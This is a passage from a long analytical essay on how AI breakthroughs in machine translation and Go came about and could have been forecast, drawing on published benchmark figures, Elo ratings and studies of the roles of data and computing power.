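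These averages depend heavily on the correction, which supplies 8.3 of the 10.3 points in adequacy. The 2007 texts had been public for years, and if the current system had been trained on some of them, they would have looked too easy and the correction would be too large. The gain from 2007 to 2012 was therefore probably less than ten points, but there was no general stall, with English to German the exception.

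The record is better for English–German. In 2016 Rico Sennrich of the University of Edinburgh published BLEU scores for the university's systems for that pair, using a neural system from Montreal for 2015. All the scores were on the same test set.

| Year | Phrase-based | Statistical with grammar | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20.3 | 19.4 | |
| 2014 | 20.9 | 20.2 | |
| 2015 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 18.9 |
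| 2016 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 24.7 |

Phrase-based translation gained 1.2 BLEU points in three years, which fits the definition of a stall. Systems that added grammatical structure did better, and the best score without a neural network rose by about 0.6 points a year. The neural system of 2016 beat that score by 2.6 points, equal to a little over four years of earlier progress, which is about the same as the estimate for speech recognition. The real jump may have been larger, because BLEU is biased towards phrase-based systems.

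### How a neural network translates

A phrase-based program joins translated fragments, using only the words near each one as context. An encoder–decoder translates the whole sentence with one two-part neural network.

The encoder reads the source sentence one word at a time, turning each word into a list of numbers and using those numbers to update a running summary of the sentence so far. The decoder starts from the final summary and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming first in the translation. The program picks a likely word, feeds it back into the decoder to get probabilities for the second word, and repeats this until the decoder produces an end marker. Training on human translations adjusts both parts together, so nobody has to build a table of phrases.

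The summary is a list of fixed length, whether the sentence has three words or fifty, and the early networks did badly on long sentences. Attention was the remedy. The encoder keeps its running summaries at all n words, h₁ to hₙ. Before each output word, a small extra network compares the decoder's current state with every h and gives each a score s. The program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

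aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

and passes the weighted average a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ to the decoder. Suppose the decoder has written "I am" and the scores for "J'", "ai" and "faim" are 0, 1 and 3. The weights come out at 4%, 11% and 84%, so the next word depends mostly on "faim". The weights change with every output word, which lets the decoder look back at any part of the source.

### From the precursors to Google's launch

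Two groups in Spain built networks with roughly this structure in 1997 and tried them on tiny artificial tasks. Enough data existed for larger tasks, although the groups are often said to have lacked both data and computing power. Even assuming only 15 words per sentence, IBM's 1993 collection of parliamentary text held some 27 million words, more than a neural system later needed to beat a phrase-based one. But no computer of the time could have trained a large network on it.

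As in speech recognition, neural networks were first used in translation as components of statistical systems. By 2008, a neural model that re-ranked a statistical system's candidate translations could add more than two BLEU points to a strong baseline. Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom at Oxford built a complete neural translation model in 2013.

In June 2014, Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues in Montreal presented an encoder–decoder, but used it only to score phrases for an existing system. In September, Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google used one to translate by itself. Five of their networks combined scored 34.8 on English to French, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based baseline and 37.0 for the best system in that year's contest. Training on 12 million sentence pairs took about ten days on eight graphics processors. Also in September, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Cho and Yoshua Bengio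 introduced attention.

Sutskever's result gave forecasters much stronger evidence than the first Toronto result in speech had. His group came within about two points of the record on one of the field's main public tests. Their method was less than two years old and used none of the phrase tables and word alignments that others had refined for a decade.

The 2015 contest had one purely neural entry, from Montreal, which was competitive but did not dominate. In 2016 neural systems won most of the language pairs. Two additions by Sennrich and his colleagues at Edinburgh account for much of the change. They split rare words into pieces, so that a limited vocabulary could cover any word. They also translated target-language text into the source language by machine and trained on the resulting pairs, a method called back-translation. This let neural systems use the one-language text that statistical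 systems had always used to estimate P(e).

Google announced its neural system on 26 September 2016, two years after the Sutskever paper. It asked people to rate translations of single sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the old phrase-based system got 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64. For English to Spanish, the scores were 4.89, 5.43 and 5.50. The new system closed about 60% of the gap to humans for Chinese to English and nearly 90% for English to Spanish, at least on isolated sentences. Google switched all its Chinese-to-English traffic to the new system at once, about 18 million translations a day.

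The computing used for training had also grown. One of Google's models took about six days to train on 96 graphics processors, roughly seven times the processor-days that Sutskever's group had reported.

### The crossing curves

The older method still outperformed neural systems in some settings, and Koehn and Knowles (2017) set out to identify them in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*. Koehn had led the development of Moses, the standard phrase-based program. He and Knowles trained Moses and a neural system on the same English–Spanish text, starting with 1/1024 of it and doubling the amount until they had used all 385.7 million words.

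| Words of training text | Phrase-based BLEU | Neural BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system overtook the statistical one at about 15 million words of training data. With the smallest sample, it translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into fluent but unrelated Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of free determination. Its translations became respectable at 1/64 of the full data, or 6 million words.

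Between the first two rows of the table, each doubling of the training data added 4.0 points to the neural score and 1.4 to the phrase-based one, though much of that difference reflects the neural system's low starting score. Between the last two rows, the gains were 1.35 and 0.93 points per doubling. This smaller gap still mattered, because at its final rate the phrase-based system would have needed nearly 3 billion words to reach the neural system's 31.1.

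The crossing point depended on what other resources each system had. When Koehn and Knowles gave the phrase-based system a language model, P(e), built from 2 billion words of Spanish, it scored 30.4 on the full data, and the neural lead shrank from 2.7 points to 0.7. Phrase-based systems in practical use normally had such a model, so the neural method overtook them only well above 15 million words.

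The quality of neural translation also depended on how closely the test text resembled the training text. A neural system trained on medical German scored 3.9 on legal texts, while a phrase-based system with the same training scored 10.2. A neural system trained on the Koran translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls." An engineer who tried the new method in 2015 on text unlike its training data could reasonably have given up on it.

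Two years later, *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2019) lowered the crossing point to about 100,000 words for German to English, where a neural system scored 16.6 and a phrase-based one 15.9. The gain came from adapting the network to small data, for instance with a smaller vocabulary and stronger safeguards against memorising the examples. The languages and texts differ from those of 2017, so the two crossing points are not strictly comparable, but these differences cannot explain a factor of about 150, and much of the apparent need for data was due to poor tuning.

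Before neural systems overtook phrase-based ones, researchers could have seen that they improved faster with more data. Koehn and Knowles published this result a year after the change, but their English–Spanish data came from the 2013 contest and Sutskever's network from 2014. Researchers had also known for years that phrase-based systems gain a fixed amount per doubling of the data. In early 2015, anyone with a few graphics processors could have trained a neural system on a quarter, a half and all of the data and compared the slopes. Papers usually reported a single score at one data size, though, so they didn't show how fast a system improved with more data.

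Such a test would have shown that neural translation had more room to grow, but not when it would take the lead. In the Edinburgh record, the neural score rose from 18.9 to 24.7 in one year, on roughly the same amount of human-translated text. So neural translation took the lead mainly because better techniques had raised its scores at every dataset size. The growth of datasets past a crossing point contributed little. The most useful sign for a forecaster in 2015 was probably how fast a two-year-old method was catching up with one that had stopped improving.

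### The parity claim of 2018 and the contests since

In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network that relies entirely on attention instead of reading word by word, which makes it faster to train. In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their transformer-based system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They meant that bilingual raters, scoring one sentence at a time, gave the system's translations and those of professional translators scores that did not differ significantly.

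Within months, two rebuttals showed that Microsoft's claim held for the test it had used, but that the test was too easy. Samuel Läubli, Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare the machine and human translations. When the translators judged the meaning of single sentences, they preferred the machine in 50% of cases and the human in 41%. For whole articles, they preferred the human in 52% and the machine in 37%. Some errors, such as translating a name in two different ways, are only noticeable across sentences. Antonio Toral and colleagues found that about half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English. Translated text is simpler and so easier to translate back. The human translators were still ahead on text originally written in Chinese.

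WMT has since adopted both corrections. Its texts now come from writers in the source language, and judges see whole paragraphs in context. Even so, human translations were in the top group for only 7 of 11 language pairs in 2024. In 2025 they were in the top group for 6 of 15, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). The best system of 2025 was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model. It was in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs and matched or beat the human translation in 10 of those. From English to Russian, Gemini scored 83.4 out of 100 and the human translation 70.5. For Icelandic, the human translation scored higher, with 87.5 to Gemini's 77.6.

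Some of these comparisons mean little. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini scored 9.8 points and the human translation 9.6, both very poor scores, and the raters hardly agreed with each other. The translators also worked under ordinary commercial conditions. Tom Kocmi, who helps to run the contest, told the trade publication Slator that parity claims are unreliable and that the translators face fatigue and time pressure and are not allowed to start from a machine draft. Like Microsoft's speech system in 2016, the best translation systems have overtaken routine professional work in many languages.

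Automatic scores have become harder to trust as systems improve. In 2025 the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except one, but human judges ranked it much lower. Its developers had trained it to maximize similar automatic scores.

The same caution applies to the automatic results from 2026. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked that year's entries within each language pair. Machine drafts corrected by people came first or second in all six pairs where they appeared, while translations that people wrote from scratch came between 8th and 20th. Either the corrected drafts are better, or the automatic judge gives higher scores to text that began as machine output, and only human ratings can settle which.

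Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, describe a field that has moved almost entirely to large language models. Their model, built at the company Cohere, scored 83.6 on the 2026 texts, compared with 70.0 for Cohere's 2025 model and 68.2 for Google Translate. A language model assigned these scores, and the developers had used the same kind of judge to select their training data. On an older test set, scored with a different measure, Google Translate (80.8) was level with the new model (80.6).

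Rule-based translation has not disappeared entirely. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes a system for Northern Sami and English built from dictionaries and hand-written rules. Northern Sami has far less translated text than IBM had from the Canadian parliament.

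## Go: tree search, neural networks and more hardware

Every game of Go has a winner, so researchers can measure progress without the human judges and disputed scores used in translation. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs took about thirty years, from 1987 or earlier until 2017, to progress from human beginner level to surpassing the best professional. Programmers changed their basic method twice during that time, around 2006 and from 2014. Both changes increased how much extra computing power improved play.

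### Why the chess method failed

*Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) describes the method that made computers superhuman at chess. A program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, the replies to those, and so on as far as time allows. It scores the last positions it reaches with a simple formula that adds up the values of the pieces and the squares they stand on. Then it plays the move that leads to the best score it can force.

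Both halves of this recipe fail in Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a Go player about 250, so there are about 1.5 million ways to play the next four moves in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. There was also no fast way to score a Go position. The stones are all alike, and each one's value depends on whether the opponent will eventually capture its group. Strong players judge this from the whole board.

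The lack of a reliable way to score positions was probably a greater obstacle than the number of possible moves. Looking further ahead helps little if a program misjudges the positions it reaches. If a program checks every sequence of moves, a computer that is 1,000 times faster lets it look about 1.9 moves further ahead in chess and 1.25 in Go, so the larger number of moves in Go cuts the benefit of faster hardware by only about a third. Go programs benefited much less than this difference would predict. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors had little effect on them from about 2000 to 2006, when processor power should have grown eightfold.

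Ratings from before 2006 are rough. At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese apprentice professionals each gave the leading program, HandTalk, 11 free moves. HandTalk won two of the three games, which puts it at about 6 kyu. But players could learn to exploit such a program. In 1998, an amateur of only 5 kyu who had studied HandTalk's weaknesses gave it 20 free moves and won, according to the match list at computer-go.info.

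### Monte Carlo tree search

The method that ended this stall needs no scoring formula. The program plays random moves for both sides until the game is over, does this thousands of times, and takes the share of wins as the value of the position. Monte Carlo tree search steers these random games towards promising moves by repeating four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves in its tree until it reaches a position where the tree ends.
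2. From there, it plays a random game to the end.
3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every tree position it passed through, and discards the rest of the random game.
4. It adds one new position to the tree.

In the first step, the program has to divide its games between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. The best-known rule, called UCT, comes from a 2006 paper by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári. It picks the move with the highest value of

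w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of random games that went through the move, w is how many of them the program won, N is the number of games from the position as a whole, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Suppose a position has three legal moves, the program has played 18 random games from it, and c is 1.

| Move | Won | Win rate | Exploration bonus | Total |
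|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 1.24 |
| B | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| C | 0 of 2 | 0.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The program chooses A. Suppose the opponent has two replies to A and the program has tried only one of them. The untried reply has n = 0, so its bonus is infinite and the program tries it next. It plays a random game from that position and loses. The reply's record becomes 0 of 1, A's becomes 7 of 11, and the whole position's becomes 10 of 19. The program also adds a follow-up move to the tree.

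Now A totals 1.15, B 1.20 and C 1.21, so the program tries C next, even though C has lost both of its games. If C loses again, its total falls to 1.00 and the program tries B next. Over many thousands of games, the program tries the better moves most often. When time runs out, it usually plays the move with the most wins, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 games are better evidence than 7 in 10.

Trying each of 250 legal moves even once at every position would take too many games. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a shortcut in which the program also keeps a tally for each point on the board, and raises it after every win in which it placed a stone there at any time. This gives a quick, rough estimate for moves the program has barely tried.

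### What extra computing power bought after 2006

Random games don't depend on each other, so many processors can play them at the same time, and more games give better estimates. According to computer-go.info, this made processing power useful again in 2006. This was a change of slope of the kind Moore had called for in speech recognition.

Later tests give an idea of how much programs gained from playing more random games per move. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014), one fixed opponent won 47% of its games against the open-source program Pachi when Pachi played 10,000 random games per move, but 11% when Pachi played 100,000. By the Elo formula, Pachi gained about 345 points from the tenfold increase, or roughly 100 per doubling. Another program, Fuego, gained about 130 points, or 40 per doubling, though with wide margins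 of error.

The program Zen rose quickly through the ranks on KGS, an online Go server, from 1 dan in 2009 to 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012 (Ball 2012, *Computers are very good at the game of Go*). Wikipedia's *Computer Go* dates the 5 dan rank to 2011, with Zen playing at 15 seconds per move on 26 processor cores. Four ranks in three years is about 300 Elo points a year. If processors doubled in power every two years, they contributed perhaps 20 to 50 of those points, and larger clusters and better programming must account for the rest.

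Progress then slowed. In July 2014 Schaeffer and colleagues described it as "slower" over the past few years, although they still expected programs to reach the top eventually. The handicap games listed at computer-go.info support the view that progress had slowed. In March 2012 Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a professional of the highest rank, with four free moves. Three years later, the program DolBaram also needed four free moves to beat Cho Chikun, another top professional, and Crazy Stone lost to him with three. With four free moves, Zen beat Chou Chun-hsun in June 2012 but lost to him in 2015. By late 2015, Zen and Crazy Stone had both reached 6 dan on KGS, only one rank above Zen's level in 2012.

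More hardware alone would not have closed the gap with professionals soon. On the Elo scale that Silver and colleagues used, Crazy Stone stood at 1,929 points in 2015 and the European champion Fan Hui at 2,908. If each doubling of computing power added 100 points, Crazy Stone would have needed about 900 times as much to catch up. At 40 points per doubling, it would have needed more than 20 million times as much. The change of 2006 was a good sign that the first stall was over but a weak sign that programs would soon beat professionals, which took another nine years and another method.

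### Networks that predict expert moves

Monte Carlo programs had little information about which moves were worth examining, and Maddison and colleagues write that many researchers saw this as the main bottleneck. Strong players recognise good moves at a glance, so programmers tried to train programs on game records to predict experts' moves. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) lists the earlier attempts. A small neural network predicted 25% of professional moves in 2003, and by 2013 the best method, based on large catalogues of stone patterns, predicted 41% of strong amateurs' moves. None of these predictors could play a decent game on its own.

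In December 2014, two groups reported how well deep networks could predict moves in Go. Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, predicted 44.4% of expert moves in one collection of games and 41.1% in another. The other group was Maddison, at the University of Toronto, and three co-authors who worked at Google Brain or at DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought that year. Their 12-layer network predicted 55% of moves on KGS. One of the co-authors, Aja Huang, is a 6-dan player and predicted about 52% of moves in a sample of the same positions.

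The network could also play without search, by choosing its most probable move. It beat GNU Go, a program of the older type, in 97% of games and was about level with Pachi at 10,000 random games per move, a search that visits some two million positions. The group also trained smaller versions. The last column of the table is calculated from the win rates with the Elo formula.

| Network | Expert moves predicted | Wins against GNU Go | Elo lead over GNU Go |
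|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, narrow | 37.5% | 3% | −580 |
| 3 layers | 48.0% | 62% | 80 |
| 6 layers | 51.2% | 84% | 290 |
| 10 layers | 54.5% | 95% | 500 |
| 12 layers | 55.2% | 97% | 620 |

Over the first four rows, each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth about 64 Elo points. Strength grew steadily with accuracy, while the win rate rose sharply. On this trend, a network matches GNU Go at about 47% accuracy, which helps explain why a decade of progress from 25% to 41% had produced no useful player. The threshold depends on the network. Clark and Storkey's network beat GNU Go in 86% of games with an accuracy of only 44.4%, probably because they hid the previous moves from it. Previous moves make an expert's next move easier to guess but do little to show which move is best.

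Both papers gave reasons to expect further improvement. Clark and Storkey found that almost every increase in network size raised accuracy, and that running time was their main limit. Maddison's group found almost equal accuracy on new positions and training positions, which suggested that a larger network would do better. When they added a tree search of 100,000 random games per move, the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games.

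By the end of 2014, a forecaster could have known that the record had risen by 14 percentage points, that a large company had staff working on the problem, and that an obvious next step already worked. The first win over a professional Go player followed within ten months. Speech recognition had been in a similar position in December 2010.

Others took the same step. Facebook's program Darkforest dates from May 2015. *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017) reports that Darkforest's network alone held 3 dan on KGS. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) reports that adding a search of 75,000 random games per move brought the program to a stable 5 dan. With 5,000 random games per move, it won all 250 games against Pachi, which played 10,000 per move. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen, reportedly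 with a neural network, briefly reached about 7 dan.

### AlphaGo's two networks

DeepMind's AlphaGo has one network for each of the obstacles that had kept the chess method from working in Go. Its policy network gives every legal move a probability, so the search can ignore most of the 250 moves. Its value network estimates who will win from a given position, which provides the quickly computed score that Go had lacked. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, call evaluating positions "a problem so hard it was believed to be impossible".

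Silver and colleagues first trained the policy network on human games. A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself, and after each batch of games, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi running 100,000 random games per move. Maddison's network had won 11% against Pachi at the same setting.

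The value network was harder to train. The group began with positions from human games, but neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The group then had the policy network play more than 30 million games against itself and used one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. The finished network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games from a position with the improved policy network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

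AlphaGo combines the two networks in a tree search like the one above, with two changes. The exploration bonus for a move is now proportional to

P / (1 + n)

where P is the policy network's probability for it, so moves that look bad to the network get few visits. The value of a new position is the average of the value network's estimate and the result of one fast simulated game. This mixture did much better than either part. With both, AlphaGo rated 2,890 on a single machine, compared with 2,416 using only simulated games to judge positions and 2,177 using only the value network.

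AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games in October 2015, but lost two of the five informal games they played with less thinking time. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. It had larger networks and ran on 48 tensor processing units, chips that Google designed for neural networks. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, later rated this version at 3,739 Elo points, up from 3,144 for the one that had played Fan Hui five months earlier.

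### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

Shortly after DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that it was less sudden than it looked. He compared Crazy Stone, developed by a small team with modest hardware, to AlphaGo, which had a team of 15 to 20 people and far more computing power than any earlier Go program had used. He noted that extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 Elo points to well over 3,000, from amateur to professional level. DeepMind also had a large collection of game records, though Brundage had not checked what its rivals used. He thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the published trend, but was unsure whether it was ahead at all after adjusting for hardware, data and effort.

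Silver and colleagues published the hardware test on which he relied.

| Graphics processors | Ordinary processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

The range is as wide as Brundage described, but more than half of it comes from adding a second graphics processor, which a small team could have afforded. With only one, the two networks probably had to share it, running one at a time. Between 8 and 280 processors, each doubling added about 54 points, within the 40 to 100 estimated for Pachi and Fuego.

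The same tests are also evidence of a real jump in method. With one graphics processor, AlphaGo was still about 250 points, or one amateur rank, stronger than Crazy Stone, and with two it was about 800 points stronger. When the group removed both networks and kept the rest of the program, AlphaGo's rating on a single machine fell from 2,890 to 1,457, a loss of about six amateur ranks that put it well below Crazy Stone. The comparison slightly favours the networks, because the graphics processors sit idle without them. But this also means that the new method let programmers use a kind of hardware that Crazy Stone and Zen did not use.

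The evidence supports Brundage's point about effort better than his point about data. Training AlphaGo's networks took 50 graphics processors about four weeks and would have taken a single one about four years. Few developers of Go programs had access to that much computing power. But the game records were not new. Maddison's group had used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games in 2014, and the AlphaGo paper gives the same figures.

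Zen's later results show that professional strength did not require 1,202 processors. In 2016 Zen, now with neural networks and running on one server with four graphics cards, won one of three even games against Cho Chikun, who had beaten Crazy Stone the year before while giving it three free moves. In March 2017 it beat Ichiriki Ryo, a professional 7 dan, in an even game. By then Zen's developers could copy a published design and had a corporate sponsor, so these results don't show that they would have reached this level alone. DeepMind's money and staff probably did more to bring the date forward than to raise the level the method could reach.

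The number of years of progress the jump represents depends heavily on the pace chosen for comparison. Andy Okun, reporting from a Go summit in China in 2017, gives David Silver's estimate that the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui could give Zen or Crazy Stone four free moves, or about four ranks. Programs had gained 11 ranks in 18 years, from HandTalk's 6 kyu in 1997 to 6 dan in 2015, and at that pace four ranks equal 6.5 years of progress. They equal three years at the fast pace of 2009–2012 and twelve years at the slow pace of 2012–2015. Silver warned that handicaps between programs may not carry over to games against people. Comparing AlphaGo with the version of Zen that briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016 would also reduce the gap by about a quarter. At the 1997–2015 pace, though, the jump was larger than the roughly four years estimated for speech recognition and translation.

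### How much the human games mattered

In 2017 DeepMind tested whether a program needed human game records at all. AlphaGo Zero starts with random weights and the rules of the game. A single network does both jobs, giving a list of move probabilities p and a value v for each position. The program plays against itself and runs a tree search before every move. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, and the share of visits that each move receives gives an improved list of probabilities, π. At the end of the game, with the result z equal to +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, training adjusts the weights to reduce

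(z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …)

together with a small penalty on large weights. The first part moves the value towards the actual result. The second part moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search. A better network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle starts again.

Silver and colleagues report that, after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, using 4 tensor processing units against the older program's 48. The group also trained an identical network on human games from KGS. It was stronger at first and always better at predicting human moves, with 60.4% accuracy, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

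AlphaGo Master had nearly the same design as AlphaGo Zero, but it began training on human games and kept some hand-made features. Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. After a longer training run of 40 days, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185, against Master's 4,858, and won their match 89–11. By 2017, therefore, starting from human games gave no lasting advantage.

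Human games may still have been necessary in 2015. AlphaGo Zero had a better network, and two of its design changes were each worth around 600 Elo points when the group tested them separately. Learning without human examples also took an enormous amount of computation. In the first three days, the program played 4.9 million games against itself at about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts 150 moves, more than 1,000 games must have been running at any one time. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, cites an OpenAI estimate that training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, the largest AI experiment six years earlier. In 2015, training on human games could bring a network to a level from which self-play could improve it, using relatively little computation.

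The game records would have been of little use as a warning sign, because researchers had been training programs on them since at least 2003. Programs later became able to learn more from the records, and then to use more computation in their place. Extra computation continued to improve programs that already played above the human level. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), Facebook's reconstruction of a successor to AlphaGo Zero, found that doubling the number of simulated games per move still added about 200 Elo points to the finished program, at least twice the gain from a doubling in Pachi.

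## Studies that compare many breakthroughs, and cases where the signals misled

Programmers had trained Go programs on records of human games for more than a decade before AlphaGo, so new data did not set off that breakthrough. In early 2016, shortly before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that AI breakthroughs are usually set off by new data.

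### Six breakthroughs and the age of their data

*Datasets Over Algorithms*, an essay published by Edge, lists six well-known AI successes and how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of each.

| Year | Success | Main algorithm | Age | Main dataset | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Human-level speech recognition | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken Wall Street Journal articles | 3 |
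| 1997 | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005 | Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion words and symbols from the web | 0 |
| 2011 | IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy! | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents, mostly reference works | 1 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet recognises objects almost as well as people | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet, 1.5 million labelled photographs | 4 |
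| 2015 | DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games | Q-learning | 23 | A collection of over 50 Atari games | 2 |
| | Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross concluded that the right algorithm has often been published but goes unused until someone assembles a large, good dataset. If so, a new dataset would be an excellent sign that a breakthrough will follow in about three years.

Several of his dates are open to dispute. The 1994 entry is hardly a breakthrough, since a good recogniser still got 43% of words wrong on telephone calls in 1995. He dates convolutional networks from 1989, although GoogLeNet built directly on a much larger network from 2012, and Q-learning from 1992, although the version that learned Atari games from the screen dates from 2013. For Watson's dataset, he instead uses the latest update of its documents, although Wikipedia had existed since 2001. Changing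 only the dates for convolutional networks, Q-learning and Watson lowers the average age of the algorithms to 10.8 years and raises that of the datasets to 4.2, which makes the algorithms less than three times as old as the datasets instead of nearly seven times.

Some of the datasets could not have been old in any case. ImageNet and the Atari collection were also the tests on which the programs succeeded, so those successes could not have come before the datasets existed. The Atari program produced its own training data by playing, and Google collected its text in the same year as part of building the system. Developers generally use the newest data and computers they can get, whatever was holding them back before. A column for the age of the hardware would probably have contained even smaller numbers, and by the same reasoning hardware would have been the bottleneck.

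The list also leaves out datasets that led to no breakthrough, or to one only after a long delay. Laboratories had the Switchboard recordings for over twenty years before Microsoft's system matched professional transcribers on them. By 1993 IBM had more translated text than a neural system later needed to beat a phrase-based one. After the quiz show, IBM tried and failed to turn Watson into an adviser on cancer treatment. One Texas hospital spent $62 million on the project before giving up, and IBM sold most of its health data business in 2022.

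Wissner-Gross also suggested in 2016 that, given the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might already be enough for machines to write long texts at human level and pass standard examinations within a few years. Language models were passing many such examinations by 2023, so he was right about the outcome and roughly right about the date. But those models used the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, and far more compute than anyone had used in 2016.

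### The case for computing power

In *The big freeze*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec (1998) blamed slow progress in AI on a lack of computing power. Computers became far cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but AI laboratories bought more machines instead of faster ones. A typical AI program ran on about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) throughout, which Moravec considered less powerful than an insect's brain. According to *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of his argument, the cost of an AI researcher's computer fell over the same period from millions of dollars to a few thousand. From 1990 the cost stopped falling and power doubled every year, reaching about 1,000 MIPS in 2000. Chess was the main exception. Computer companies lent their best machines to run chess programs for the prestige, and the programs improved steadily.

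This was a minority view. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected that if progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, then firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest should speed it up, which few people would believe. He added that many researchers had deliberately chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, so there was no reason to expect faster processors to help.

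Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for supercomputers, and that the cheap special-purpose ones had been disappointing. In 1992 he tried to run a robot program on a machine with 4,096 small processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, the equivalent of two of his desktop workstations. He accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but still thought that computing power determined how fast AI progressed under existing conditions.

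His account fits the years before 1990 better than those after. Speech recognition and Go progressed slowly in the early 2000s, although computers kept getting faster. More computing power may have been necessary for all three breakthroughs, but it did not indicate when they would happen.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), argues that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first and then stops helping. He says a breakthrough eventually comes instead from search and learning methods that use more and more computation. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

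Sutton's rule is hard to dispute as a description of what eventually won, but it is less useful for prediction. Gaussian mixtures and phrase-based translation were also general methods that learned from data, and Sutton himself counts the hidden Markov models of speech recognition among the winners. Someone who applied his rule in 2005 would have backed the methods that were about to stall. The rule needs to be combined with a measurement of whether a method still improves with more computing power or data.

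In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) estimated how much computing power contributed to performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Differences in computing power accounted for 49% to 94% of the differences in performance. In chess the figure was 88%, and a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points.

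These percentages probably overstate the role of computing. Chess programs used 38% more computing power each year on average, but programmers were also improving the software over the same decades, and a statistical fit cannot easily separate two things that rise together. Thompson and colleagues mention a more direct test, which estimated that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at about Kasparov's level. Deep Blue reached that level several years later with far more hardware. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace attributed about half of chess progress to hardware, though she called the estimates very noisy.

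### Dividing up the progress in image recognition

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives a similar estimate for image recognition, attributing about 45% of progress to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends. It is based on a formula fitted to the accuracy of more than a hundred programs on ImageNet. The formula uses each program's compute, number of training images and year of publication, which stands in for the quality of the algorithms.

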